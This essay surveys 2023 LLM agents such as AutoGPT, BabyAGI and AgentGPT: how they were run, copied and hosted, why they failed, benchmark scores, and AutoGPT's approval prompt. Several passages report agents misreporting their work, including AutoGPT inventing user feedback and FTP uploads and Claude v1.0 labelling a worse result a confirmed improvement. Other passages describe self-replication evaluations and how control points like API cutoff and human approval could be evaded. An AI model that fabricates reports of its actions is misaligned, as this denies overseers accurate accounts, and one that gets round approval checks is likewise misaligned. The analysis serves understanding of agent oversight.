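Shen and colleagues worked at Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia, and Microsoft's GitHub account hosts the code for HuggingGPT under the name JARVIS. Their system uses ChatGPT to coordinate specialized models from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It works in four stages:

1. ChatGPT turns the user's request into a list of tasks and notes which ones depend on others.
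2. For each task, the program finds models of the right type and ranks them by number of downloads. ChatGPT chooses one from the top of the ranking by reading the descriptions.
3. The program runs the chosen models, in parallel where tasks do not depend on each other.
4. ChatGPT writes an answer from the results.

In one plan, one task detects the pose of a figure in a picture, and another generates a new picture from that pose and the words "a girl reading a book". The generation task lists pose detection as a dependency, so the program runs pose detection first and passes on the result directly. In LangChain's BabyAGI, a result could reach a later task only if the creation call wrote it into the task's name.

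HuggingGPT makes its whole plan in one call and does not add to it afterwards, so it ends when the tasks are finished. Planning step by step needs many more model calls, and Shen and colleagues warned that one wrong step could send the program into an endless loop. Planning all at once avoids that but does not guarantee that each step is correct, and they did not claim that it was always better.

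An example in the HuggingGPT paper illustrates the weakness. Asked to describe a picture, HuggingGPT ran five models. Most identified dogs, but the object detector reported a bus and an airplane, both with more than 99% confidence. The plan had no step for resolving a conflict, and ChatGPT's final answer described four dogs playing in the grass without mentioning the bus or the airplane.

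## What it took to run, copy and host an agent

AutoGPT, which one game programmer had started, drew more attention than HuggingGPT, whose code was hosted on Microsoft's GitHub account. Any GitHub user can bookmark a project by giving it a star. On 2 April 2023 AutoGPT gained 1,509 stars and HuggingGPT gained 445, according to *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023), an issue of the daily newsletter Changelog Nightly. Two weeks later AutoGPT had more stars than PyTorch, a standard library for training AI models. Interested people could quickly make working copies because they needed very little to run the program, copy it or put it on a website.

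### Running it

The README of 9 April required the programming language Python, an OpenAI API key and a key for Pinecone, an online database that stored the agent's vector memory and had a free plan. The user downloaded the code, installed its libraries with one command, pasted the keys into a settings file and started the program with another command. The Pinecone key soon became optional. Les Pounder's walkthrough for Tom's Hardware that month, *How To Create Your Own Auto-GPT AI Agent*, required only a Windows PC and an OpenAI account.

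The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so users did not need a powerful PC. ByteXD wrote in a beginners' tutorial that a "low spec laptop" was enough. New OpenAI accounts could come with $18 of free credit, and the editor-in-chief of Tom's Hardware used his without entering a payment method. Once the credit ran out, every API call cost money. AutoGPT's developers asked for donations in the README because a full day of work on the project could cost $20 in API charges. Users without GPT-4 access could run the program on GPT-3.5 alone.

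Some people still could not install AutoGPT. One reader of Pounder's guide did not know where to type the installation command, worked it out with ChatGPT's help, and then got a message that the app could not run on their PC. Several others could not find the file the guide told them to launch, most likely because AutoGPT's developers had since moved it. Someone who had never used a command line could get AutoGPT running, but it might take an evening.

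### Copying it

Copying AutoGPT required a free GitHub account but, unlike running it, no OpenAI key. GitHub's "fork" button puts a full copy of a project in the user's own account, where they can change it. Richards had released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, publish and sell a program if they keep the copyright notice. By 2026 the repository had a custom licence, but a new licence does not withdraw the permission that came with earlier copies.

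Someone also repackaged Auto-GPT for PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install libraries. The instructions there, like those in a fork on GitHub, included the warning that "NOTHING WILL WORK" until the user had set up a paid OpenAI account. Other builders extended the original with plugins, which give the agent more commands. The number of approved plugins rose from 2 to almost 20 in two weeks, according to Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for the venture capital firm Sequoia.

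A builder could also do without Richards's code. Chen spent an afternoon reading the source of several popular agents and found their core loops "pretty straightforward". LangChain had already rebuilt part of AutoGPT from its own components. A programmer called vlameiras wrote *nanoAGI*, a smaller program that combined ideas from AutoGPT, BabyAGI and LangChain. He or she wrote it mainly to learn, and told readers there was "nothing innovative about it". BabyAGI was even easier to take apart because it had only 105 working lines of code. Noze, an Italian technology company, describes it as "more read, forked and reshaped than used in production".

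Nakajima said on *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he built his first AI experiments with no-code tools and switched to code when he realised ChatGPT could write it for him. BabyAGI grew out of a prototype he set himself to make in a weekend, and he counted it as his seventieth AI project. OpenAI therefore supplied both the model that ran these agents and a chatbot that could help people write them.

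### Hosting it

Someone who wanted to offer an agent to the public needed a website and an API key, either their own or each visitor's. AgentGPT's three builders, Asim Shrestha, Adam Watkins and Srijan Subedi, had been making a tool to help engineers fix software failures. They switched to a general agent when they saw AutoGPT and BabyAGI become popular. Ecosyste.ms dates their repository to 7 April, eight days after Richards posted his demonstration. Watkins, interviewed by Chakrabarti in *AgentGPT*, attributed the project's success more to being early and easy to use than to any technical advance. The builders wrote the loop in TypeScript, a language for web applications, so that it ran in the visitor's browser.

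Paying for the model was harder. AgentGPT let people start without a key but limited how many tasks the agent could create, and visitors could raise the limit by entering their own key, according to Lifehacker Australia. About ten weeks after launch, the builders' OpenAI bill was around $1,000 a day. Watkins, who was backpacking in Europe when the site took off, recalled getting up at 3 a.m. every day to make sure they did not go broke.

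Other hosts passed the cost on to their visitors. Cognosys, a similar site, was free until demand led its builders to ask visitors for their own keys. A browser version of AutoGPT by a team called SamurAI asked for a key from its launch on 17 April. According to hunted.space, it was the top product of the day on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new software. A host that used visitors' keys could serve any number of people for little more than the price of a website, but the visitors had to open an OpenAI account and give a stranger a key that could be used to spend their money.

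### What the popularity figures measure

The April 2023 figures for AutoGPT's growth on GitHub come mainly from daily lists such as Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023), and the recent ones from two trackers, Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* and Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*.

| Date | Stars | Forks | Source |
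|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2023 | 2,104 | not given | Changelog Nightly |
| 12 April 2023 | over 33,000 | not given | Know Your Meme |
| 14 April 2023 | 59,090 | 8,177 | Tech Garden |
| 15 April 2023 | 67,717 | 9,729 | Tech Garden |
| 16 April 2023 | about 74,000 | not given | Lifehacker Australia |
| 14 April 2026 | 183,400 | 46,200 | Star History |
| 27 November 2026 | 188,200 | 46,800 | Trendshift |

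The figure for 12 April comes from one of Richards's tweets. It may have been slightly out of date, since it implies a gain of 13,000 stars a day until the 14th and then 8,627 on the 15th.

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, appears to have done the most to make AutoGPT famous. The project had 2,104 stars on 2 April, and 72% of them had arrived that day, when he wrote about "AutoGPTs". Know Your Meme credits his post with the surge in interest. His post had more than 4,700 likes after ten days, while Richards's demonstration had about 10,600 views after two weeks.

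A star shows that someone with a GitHub account was interested at one moment, even if they never downloaded anything. Chen noted that AutoGPT had overtaken Python in stars, but AutoGPT cannot run without Python, so the ranking does not measure use. Star totals also rarely fall, because few people remove their stars. AutoGPT had 183,400 stars in April 2026, when it was gaining 48 a week, and it already had more than a third of that total on 15 April 2023.

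Forks are a somewhat better sign of activity, since the person wanted a copy to keep or alter. But many people never touch their fork again, and others download the code without forking it. Star History lists 811 contributors, who had all done some work on the project. AutoGPT also had more than 50,000 members on the chat service Discord, according to OpenUK's undated profile *Toran Bruce Richards*. People join such servers for help or conversation, so membership doesn't show that they ever ran an agent.

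User counts from hosted sites are a closer measure of use, because a visitor to AgentGPT could start a run with a click. Watkins claimed more than 100,000 users in the first week. About ten weeks later, Shrestha put the number at over 10,000 users a day, and Subedi later wrote on Product Hunt that AgentGPT had reached a million users in its first few months. thenote.app's *After AgentGPT's success, Reworkd pivots to web-scraping AI agents*, a summary of a press report, gives 100,000 *daily* users within a week, which is probably a garbled version of Watkins's figure. The builders were selling a product when they gave these numbers, and no outside count confirms them.

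Their OpenAI bill, also self-reported, is more informative. $1,000 divided among 10,000 daily users is ten cents each. That would have paid for less than half of one full-length GPT-4 prompt, so most free runs must have been very short or used a cheaper model. The bill excludes visitors who entered their own keys.

There is no reliable figure for AutoGPT itself. It ran on users' machines and sent requests straight to OpenAI, so Richards had no log of them. OpenAI could have estimated the figure, because every copy with the standard prompt sent the same fixed sentences.

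### What people tried to do with the agents

Most of the reported uses were office chores. One user asked AutoGPT to survey the headphone market, list the top five with their pros, cons and prices, save the analysis and stop. Another, Sully Omar, pretended to own a shoe company and asked for its five main competitors in waterproof shoes. He was impressed when the agent noted that some reviews might be biased or fake. Inc42's *AI's Newborn Auto-GPT, Explained!* lists a stock analyser, an automated product reviewer and a podcast made from scratch. Kahn also mentions sales prospecting with BabyAGI and several attempts to write, test and debug software.

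Pounder asked AutoGPT for projects for the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and it produced a file of ideas. When his publication asked it for a Windows 11 how-to, "the result was awful". Watkins used AgentGPT to plan an evening in Berlin. In his own early tests, Nakajima told his prototype to make the world a better place, and then to make as many paper clips as possible, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that ruins the world in pursuit of that goal. The prototype began by proposing safety protocols.

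These accounts come mostly from people who chose to post their results. They are good evidence of what people wanted an agent to do, but poor evidence of how often it succeeded. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, called AutoGPT a "fun experiment" and wrote that most of the demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked". Chen also called them cherry-picked. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that general-purpose agents had limited capacity for specific tasks beyond making lists.

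Press coverage ranged from excitement to alarm, sometimes within one article. On 4 April, Motherboard said AutoGPT turned a language model into "an independent agent capable of carrying out actions and learning from its mistakes". Fortune illustrated Kahn's article with a baby in a devil costume, although he said early on that BabyAGI was less scary than it sounded. SamurAI advertised its site as the "First Signs of AGI". Firstpost disliked the promoters more than the program and complained about "crypto bros who became ChatGPT bros". Chen suspected that the agents' popularity had done more to spread fear of superintelligence than to bring superintelligence closer.

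### Who could have stopped the spread

Copies of AutoGPT would have stayed online even if Richards had deleted his repository. By 14 April it had 8,177 forks, which GitHub keeps when the original is deleted, and the licence allowed their owners to continue the project. Nakajima would still have described his own agent if Richards had published nothing, since he did so two days before Richards's demonstration, and the two men apparently reached similar designs separately.

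LangChain's version of BabyAGI with tools had shown that holding back part of a design did little to stop others from building it. Once the whole design fitted in a script of about a hundred lines, which a chatbot could help write, one builder's refusal to publish it would have kept it from very few people.

If both Richards and Nakajima had kept quiet about their programs, the wave might have come later and been smaller. AgentGPT's builders changed course only after they saw those first two programs succeed, and many who copied AutoGPT had probably never thought of building an agent. But the delay would probably have been short, because at least two people had the same idea within weeks of GPT-4's release.

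GitHub had more power than either of them because it could have removed AutoGPT and all its forks together. That would have made the program harder to find, but the copies on PyPI and on people's computers would have remained, and anyone could have pasted a program as short as BabyAGI into a forum post. GitHub would also have needed a rule that banned AutoGPT but allowed similar projects, including the HuggingGPT code of its parent company, Microsoft.

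The hosts could have closed their sites, which would have shut out people who could not install Python. But each host controlled only its own site, and visitors could move to another. The limits that AgentGPT and Cognosys imposed seem to have been about money.

Payment also offered little control over how agents were used. A card company could see a charge from OpenAI but not what the calls had been for. The README urged users to set a spending limit on their accounts, but doing so was voluntary.

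The copies had thousands of owners, but nearly all of them depended on OpenAI's models. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that most of these agents relied on calls to OpenAI's API. AutoGPT could also use the same models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's cooperation to cut off access completely. Yang and colleagues tested the same loop with other models and found them poor substitutes for GPT-4.

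If OpenAI had refused requests from looped programs in April 2023, most copies would have stopped working or become much worse, whoever had written them. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise those requests. AutoGPT's fixed sentences were easy to spot, but any user could reword them, and a single request from an agent can look much like one from an ordinary program. OpenAI's control was also unlikely to last. Benaich thought builders might later be able to base agents on free, open-source models as capable as GPT-4, which they could run without an account anywhere.

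## Why the agents failed

AutoGPT and BabyAGI did not get far in April 2023, even without anyone stopping them. Avram Piltch, the editor-in-chief of Tom's Hardware, used both programs over a couple of weeks and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". In his most successful session, AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to make a three-page website, and neither the design nor the writing was very good. The reviewer for New Atlas found AutoGPT's initial plans impressive and enjoyed watching it search and analyse, but thought it was better at talking about tasks than at doing them.

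Piltch pointed out that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also make many mistakes in ordinary use. Someone chatting with a model can correct a bad answer in the next message, but an agent program puts the bad answer into its next prompt.

### Repeated steps

A user running AutoGPT on GPT-3.5 asked it to advertise a nonprofit. The model proposed a reasonable campaign that began with research and ended with monitoring the results. According to the user's forum post, *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, it then did the research or the brainstorming more than twenty times in a row, and nothing the user typed got it to move on. The New Atlas reviewer saw something similar when AutoGPT could not navigate a website and kept searching Google without making progress.

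AutoGPT's code did not track progress, so when a search returned nothing useful, the next prompt was nearly the same as the last, and the model was likely to return nearly the same command. The repeats probably made the problem worse, because AutoGPT saved each one to both the history and the vector memory. After a few rounds, the recent messages and the recalled ones all described the same search.

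BabyAGI kept a task list but still repeated itself. When Piltch asked it to choose and write five Windows 11 how-tos, it listed its topics and wrote the first tutorial, then changed the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic from two steps earlier. The prioritization call rewrites the list every round, which made these restarts easy.

AutoGPT's memory cannot be the only reason agents get stuck in loops. Yang and colleagues tested AutoGPT in the text game ALFWorld and compared it with an agent that had learned from demonstrations and used none of AutoGPT's code. In one game, the trained agent went to the same cabinet more than ten times in a row.

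A builder could have caught exact repeats with a few lines of code. That would have stopped the trained agent at the cabinet but missed a model that reworded the same research task each time.

### Lost context

In April 2023, Andrej Karpathy listed the "finite context window" among the model's limits and said the model could "go off the rails". After AutoGPT's code dropped the oldest messages, the model answered from the rest as confidently as before, without indicating that anything was missing. The code dropped messages sooner with GPT-3.5, which had a smaller window.

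The New Atlas reviewer had AutoGPT prepare a campfire singalong. It chose five easy songs and began compiling lyrics and chords, then replaced one of the songs. This could easily happen if the original list had dropped out of the prompt, though there may have been another cause.

Agents could also keep track of earlier findings without a longer window. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) tested agents on machine-learning experiments in *MLAgentBench* and built their own agent for comparison. Its prompt contained only the last three steps, but the model had to include an updated "Research Plan and Status" in every reply, so it kept copying its main findings forward. In one run, the agent had to improve a program that sorts small images into categories. It began with a six-point plan, and by step 10 it had added that the original program was right 52.5% of the time, that a higher learning rate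 had made it much worse and that a larger network had reached 64.3%. The agent still had these results, although some of the steps that produced them had left the prompt.

BabyAGI's task list could have served the same purpose if it had included the results, although copying a summary forward helps only if the summary is accurate.

### Invented results that came back as facts

Piltch's website was for Geek-in-Chief Designs, a company he had made up. He told AutoGPT only that it was a web design firm and that it did not collect or sell user data. The home page described a team of experienced developers who delivered complex projects on time. The privacy policy contradicted his instructions by stating that the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour.

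AutoGPT also reported actions it had not taken. While writing a Windows tutorial, it said it would test the draft on a sample group of users. Piltch approved this out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", although the text had barely changed. During the website job, it wrote about uploading the files to a server, though it had no command or password for doing so. Its next thought referred to "our successes with FTP(S) transfer", FTP being a common way to upload files.

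An invention like this is just one wrong sentence in a chat, but an agent adds it to the history, and the model reads it in the next prompt as part of what has happened so far. AutoGPT labeled the results of commands, but the label didn't guarantee that the text came from outside the model. If the model asked a sub-agent to comment on the tutorial, for example, the program returned the sub-agent's text as a command result, just as it would return text from a real web page. Piltch's user feedback may have come from a sub-agent in this way. He concluded that AutoGPT had asked only itself for feedback.

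Huang and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a "Fact Check" field, where the model had to mark whether each claim in its status report had been confirmed. This sometimes worked. After one edit, the model correctly wrote that it still had to run the new program to measure its performance. In another run, Anthropic's Claude v1.0 recorded an original accuracy of 51.80%, changed a setting and got 26.35%. It reported this as a 10% improvement and marked the claim as confirmed. The researchers counted invented or misread results in about a fifth of Claude v1.0's runs on this task.

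A model checks its own work poorly because, reading the same text, it is likely to make the same mistake. Better models seem to resist bad text in the prompt. In ALFWorld, Yang and colleagues added a suggestion from a trained agent at each step, and many of these suggestions were repetitive or misleading. GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 7.5% to 3.0%, and it lost some games it could win unaided. GPT-4 disagreed with 85% of the suggestions, and its success rate rose slightly, from 48.5% to 51.5%.

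### Goals that left things out

Piltch accepted some of the blame for his website because he had supplied so little information, but he wrote that a human designer would have asked questions. He considered the lack of follow-up questions the biggest problem with these agents. AutoGPT had no command for asking the user a question, so the model had to guess whatever the goal left out.

At least one builder saw this quickly. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, stevenic described an `ask` command as the key addition to his own replacement program. The command let the model ask the user a question and wait for the answer.

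BabyAGI's default objective was "Solve World Hunger". Piltch's copy produced a plan to work with governments and set up food banks, which a program on his PC could not do. An objective this broad also provides no way to distinguish useful tasks from useless ones, since almost anything about food or poverty could count as progress.

Precise goals can leave out something essential too. One task in Huang and colleagues' benchmark was to predict the progression of Parkinson's disease, scored by an error measure called SMAPE, for which lower is better. A specialist would have known this, but it was missing from the task description, so the agent tried to raise the score. It went from 61.40 to 76.16, and the agent reported an improvement. The ability to ask questions might not have helped here either, since the model had no sign that it had misunderstood.

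Weaker models also missed steps that a short instruction implied. Yang and colleagues describe a game in which the agent must heat a mug and put it on the countertop. The agent has to work out how to heat a mug in that kitchen, and both GPT-3.5 and Claude struggled with such steps.

### No reliable test for being finished

AutoGPT relied on the model to signal that a task was complete. Piltch did not trust it to do so, so he included stopping among the goals he gave it. He had to interrupt BabyAGI from the keyboard, and thought it would otherwise have kept finding Windows topics until his OpenAI credit ran out.

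Stopping too early was just as much of a problem. Yang and colleagues report the share of ALFWorld games each agent completed, which appears to mean the share it declared done before running out of steps. GPT-3.5 completed 86.6% of its games but solved only 7.5%, so about nine in ten of the games it declared done were unsolved. GPT-4 completed 58.2% and solved 48.5%, so about one in six were unsolved. The paper also gives GPT-4 a precision of 62.8%, which does not follow from those two figures and would put the unsolved share above one in three. On either figure, GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at detecting when a task was done.

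In ordinary use, the agents' answers were often hard to check from inside the program. When Wired reporter Will Knight asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, it did not find the right one. A wrong address can look as plausible as the correct one until someone writes to it, and AutoGPT had no command for sending email. Code is easier to check because a program that crashes returns an error message that the model did not write.

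Huang and colleagues scored their agents' work after every step and found that longer runs generally made the result worse, except with Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model they tested. Some of the other agents had a better answer halfway through than at the end.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a task needs $n$ steps, that every one of them has to go right, and that each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of the others. The chance of finishing the task is then

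$$P = p^n.$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

This explains why a model can seem reliable in a chat but usually fail in a loop. A person who gets a good answer from ChatGPT 95% of the time will be pleased with it. An agent with the same success rate per step completes a twenty-step task about 36% of the time, and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. The table also shows that improving the model's success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing fifty steps from 8% to 61%.

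But the formula treats every error as fatal, and many are not. AutoGPT's imaginary upload did no harm to the three web pages already on Piltch's disk. A programmer's agent can run a script, read the error message and fix the line. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do damage, the effective success rate per step becomes

$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,r.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, $p'$ is 0.99, so an agent that repairs four errors in five does as well over fifty steps as one that makes a fifth as many errors, though the repairs take extra steps. The causes described above kept $r$ low for AutoGPT, because the same model that made an error usually had to detect it, often after the evidence had left the prompt.

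Errors are correlated because some goals are easier than others, so an average success rate per step can make an agent look much worse than it is. Suppose that a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average is 95% per step. If every task were equally hard, it would complete about 8% of fifty-step tasks, but it completes just over half.

Within a run, correlated errors make recovery less likely. If the first attempt at a step fails and the prompt hardly changes, the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason. Huang and colleagues found that most bad plans appeared in the first few steps and that the agents had difficulty recovering from them. A wrong assumption at the start can spoil every later step, even if the model carries out each one correctly.

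If each of a task's $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. This illustrates why long tasks are hard, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular agent will succeed. No one had measured $p$ for AutoGPT's ordinary tasks, and a single figure would not have described them well.

### What a failed run cost

OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for the standard version of GPT-4. Assume a run of 50 steps, each with 7,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. These sizes are an assumption, though 7,000 is close to the most that AutoGPT's code would put into GPT-4's window. The run would cost

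$$50 \times (7 \times \$0.03 + 0.5 \times \$0.06) = 50 \times \$0.24 = \$12.$$

Input makes up $10.50 of this cost, because at every step the program sent the rules and as much history as would fit in the context window. A run with short messages would cost less, since its prompts would take more steps to fill the window.

The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* describes a couple of hours with AutoGPT that cost under 20 cents, which would not have covered one full step at GPT-4's prices. Piltch estimated that each request might cost only part of a cent, enough for about 300 tokens of GPT-4 input, which is fewer than AutoGPT's fixed rules contained. Most of the calls in both trials therefore probably went to GPT-3.5, which many copies of AutoGPT used by default. Reviewers who thought they were judging GPT-4 may have been judging mostly the older model.

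A failed run costs about as much as a successful one, and a run stuck in a loop can cost more. If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $s$, a success costs $C/s$ on average. Huang and colleagues used this formula to estimate the cost of a success for their own agent, which ran on GPT-4-turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4. Running all 13 tasks once cost about $60, and the agent succeeded 26% of the time. They estimated that accomplishing a task would cost $231, but they had divided the cost of the whole benchmark by the success rate instead of the cost of one task. One task cost about $4.60, so a success cost about $18.

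Even that figure holds only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Without a reliable check, the user of a cheap agent also has to spend time reading the failed attempts.

### How the agents scored in tests

Trials by journalists show what went wrong with the agents, but the journalists tried only a few goals and did not choose them systematically. Researchers ran larger tests in 2023 and early 2024, but the scores apply only to the models of that time.

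The most favourable results for AutoGPT came from Yang and colleagues in June 2023. They ran it on several models and compared it with agents trained on examples of each kind of task. With GPT-4, AutoGPT scored 24% in the simulated shop WebShop, against 22.7% for the trained agent, and 48.5% in ALFWorld, against 30.6%. With GPT-3.5, it scored below the trained agents on both tasks. These figures come from the paper's tables because its text swaps the ALFWorld scores of GPT-3.5 and Claude.

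Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had shown potential for practical use. The shopping result is weak evidence for that, since AutoGPT beat the trained agent by less than one task in 50 and scored lower on a measure that gives credit for partly correct purchases. However, AutoGPT had to finish in 20 steps, while the trained agent could take up to 100. The ALFWorld lead is more convincing, at 65 games to 41, and AutoGPT again had fewer steps.

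Both tests were also easier than AutoGPT's usual work, partly because the prompt included worked examples. In the shop, the agent had specific goals and could do little except search, click, go back and buy. Someone who typed a vague goal into the ordinary program could expect worse results.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that kind of use, with 466 questions that require some mix of browsing, reading files and reasoning, each with one short answer. First-level questions take a few steps, and third-level ones can take a great many. AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered 14.4% at the first level, 0.4% at the second and none at the third. People's scores fell only from 94% at the first level to 87% at the third. Compounding errors would produce a steep decline like AutoGPT's, although the harder questions also need more kinds of tools. People probably did well on the long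 questions because they notice their mistakes and go back.

In MLAgentBench, an agent succeeded if it improved on the starter code's result by at least 10%. The tasks ranged from predicting house prices to training a small language model. Huang and colleagues ran each agent eight times per task, usually with a limit of 50 actions and five hours.

| Test | Model in AutoGPT | AutoGPT's success rate | Comparison |
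|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4 | 24% | Trained agent: 22.7% |
| WebShop | GPT-3.5 | 12% | Trained agent: 22.7% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4 | 48.5% | Trained agent: 30.6% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | Trained agent: 30.6% |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4 | 14.4% | People: 93.9% |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4 | 0.4% | People: 91.8% |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4 | 0% | People: 87.3% |
| MLAgentBench | GPT-4-turbo | 2.9% | Researchers' own agent: 26.0% |
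| MLAgentBench | Claude 3 Opus | 13.5% | Researchers' own agent: 37.5% |

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks to see whether they could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles without human help. They did not test AutoGPT itself. The researchers worked at ARC Evals, later renamed METR, which had also tested GPT-4 before its release. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. The researchers warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that further training of the existing ones might already produce much more competent agents.

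### A weak model or poor scaffolding

Piltch expected the agents to improve when the language models did, but Stevenic blamed the program. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, he reported that he had stripped AutoGPT's prompt down to what he needed and that his version was "night and day better" using the same model, GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because he had tried only a few tasks and was promoting his own replacement for AutoGPT. But some of AutoGPT's faults certainly had nothing to do with the model. Its README told people not to use the main version of the code, because it "may often be in a broken state".

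The choice of model greatly affected how often the agents succeeded. When Yang and colleagues ran the same program with different models, GPT-4 succeeded twice as often as GPT-3.5 in the shop and more than six times as often in ALFWorld.

GAIA tested GPT-4 without tools, inside AutoGPT, and with plugins that people chose by hand. AutoGPT raised GPT-4's score from 9.1% to 14.4% on first-level questions but lowered it from 2.6% to 0.4% on second-level ones, so its tools were some use on short questions and apparently a hindrance on longer ones. With the hand-picked plugins, GPT-4 scored 30.3% on the first level and 9.7% on the second. Comparing those scores with AutoGPT's isn't entirely fair, because a person had already decided which tools each question needed, but they do show that GPT-4 could answer many questions that it failed inside AutoGPT.

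MLAgentBench comes closest to separating the two explanations, because its researchers ran three programs with each of two models. One was AutoGPT, another was LangChain's plain version of the ReAct loop, and the third was the researchers' own agent with the status report and fact check. Each combination had 104 runs, and their percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

| Program | With GPT-4-turbo | With Claude 3 Opus |
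|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 3 | 14 |
| LangChain's ReAct agent | 1 | 35 |
| Researchers' own agent | 27 | 39 |

With GPT-4-turbo, success depended almost entirely on the program. The researchers' specialised agent succeeded 27 times, while the other two succeeded four times between them. With Claude 3 Opus, LangChain's simple loop had only four fewer successes than the specialised agent, a difference that could easily be chance. The program seems to matter less with a stronger model, at least on these tasks.

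AutoGPT also gained from the stronger model, but much less than LangChain's agent did. Thirteen of its 14 successes with Claude 3 Opus came from two introductory exercises, on house prices and on the passengers of a fictional spaceship. Huang and colleagues note that AutoGPT had much more complicated tools, including Google search. They attribute part of LangChain's good result to its simplicity, which kept the model from changing its answer format and having its answers rejected. AutoGPT's extra features may therefore have caused it to fail at tasks the model could do.

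The comparison has a bias, since Huang and colleagues developed their own agent alongside the benchmark and could fit it to the tasks, while they had to adapt AutoGPT and LangChain's agent. The gap between those two agents is harder to explain by this bias, because other people built both.

Builders also lacked a way to measure progress. At the AI Engineer Summit in 2023, a speaker named Silen said his team could not tell whether a change made its agent better or worse until it built a benchmark. AI Engineer reports that the agent's success rate on this benchmark then rose from about 35% to 55% over August. Silen called the results noisy and unfit for a research paper, and they do not show how much of the rise came from changes to the code. But a team relying only on impressions could easily have kept features that made its agent worse.

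The agents failed partly because of AutoGPT's poor scaffolding and partly because of the model's limits. Better code could get much more out of the same model, but even the best of these programs failed on most of Huang and colleagues' tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' agents used none of AutoGPT's code and also failed on most of their tasks. Builders could improve the scaffolding themselves, but they could not train GPT-4 to notice its own mistakes, so the model's limits restrained these agents in 2023 more than any rule. OpenAI had not designed those limits as a safeguard and was already trying to remove them.

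## The approval prompt and what happened when users removed it

AutoGPT's builders did put in one deliberate control. Unless the user changed a setting, the program stopped before every command and waited for permission.

### How the prompt worked

In the 2023 code, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, the program displayed the model's thoughts, then the next command and its arguments, such as a file name. The user's typed response determined what the program did next.

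| The user typed | What the program did |
|---|---|
| `y` | Ran the command |
| `y -5` | Ran that command and the next four without asking again |
| `n` | Ended the run |
| Any other text | Skipped the command and sent the text to the model as feedback |
| Nothing | Asked again |

Pressing Enter did not approve a command, and typing "yes" in full sent the word to the model as feedback instead of running the command. But a user who typed `y -5` approved five commands and had seen only the first, because the model had not yet written the other four.

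The program added a user's feedback to the message history, but only the goals went into every prompt. Because GPT-3.5 had a small context window, a correction could drop out of the prompt after a cycle or two unless the similarity search retrieved it. That may be why the user whose agent kept brainstorming for a nonprofit could not get it to move on.

In continuous mode, the program still displayed each command but ran it without waiting for approval. The user could set a maximum number of cycles. Without one, the agent normally ran until the model returned `task_complete` or the user pressed Ctrl+C.

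### The warning and the disclaimer

AutoGPT's README put a skull next to the heading for continuous mode. It called the mode "potentially dangerous" and "NOT recommended", and warned that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. The instructions for switching it on came directly below. The README also used continuous mode in an example of how to start the program in Docker, a tool for running software in isolation, without repeating the warning. AutoGPT's later user guide still included both the mode and the warning.

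The disclaimer made users "solely responsible" for what they did with the program's output. They accepted all the risks of using it, including lost data and system failure. The agent might take actions that did not meet legal requirements, and users had to make sure it complied. Each user also agreed to cover the builders' losses and legal fees if someone made a claim over that user's agent.

The disclaimer made users responsible for what their agents did. This was fairly reasonable while the approval prompt was on, since the user had at least seen each command. In continuous mode, the user took responsibility for commands that perhaps nobody had read. A stranger harmed by an agent had not agreed to the disclaimer. It could affect who paid for the harm afterwards, but it did not change what the agent could do.

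### What a person at the prompt could catch

Users could easily judge some commands, such as `send_tweet`, which came with the text of the tweet, and `delete_file`, which came with the name of the file. `execute_python_file` was harder to judge because its argument was only the name of a script. To know what the script would do, the user had to understand Python and either open the file or remember its contents from when the model wrote it.

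Other mistakes did not show up in any single command. The user in the headphones example could have read and approved all four commands and still received prices from 2021. Approval also did not guarantee that a command would do what the model had described. Piltch, for example, approved a test of his tutorial on sample users, which the program had no means of running.

Approval also took time. If the model needs 30 seconds for each reply and the user needs 20 to read the command and decide, a run of 50 steps takes about 42 minutes, and the user has to stay for all of it. If the user types `y -10` each time to approve ten commands at once, the decisions take less than two minutes in total, but the user checks only 5 of the 50 commands. Even someone who approves every step individually may stop reading. Many of an agent's commands were searches and page visits, and after forty harmless ones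 the user has little reason to look closely at the next.

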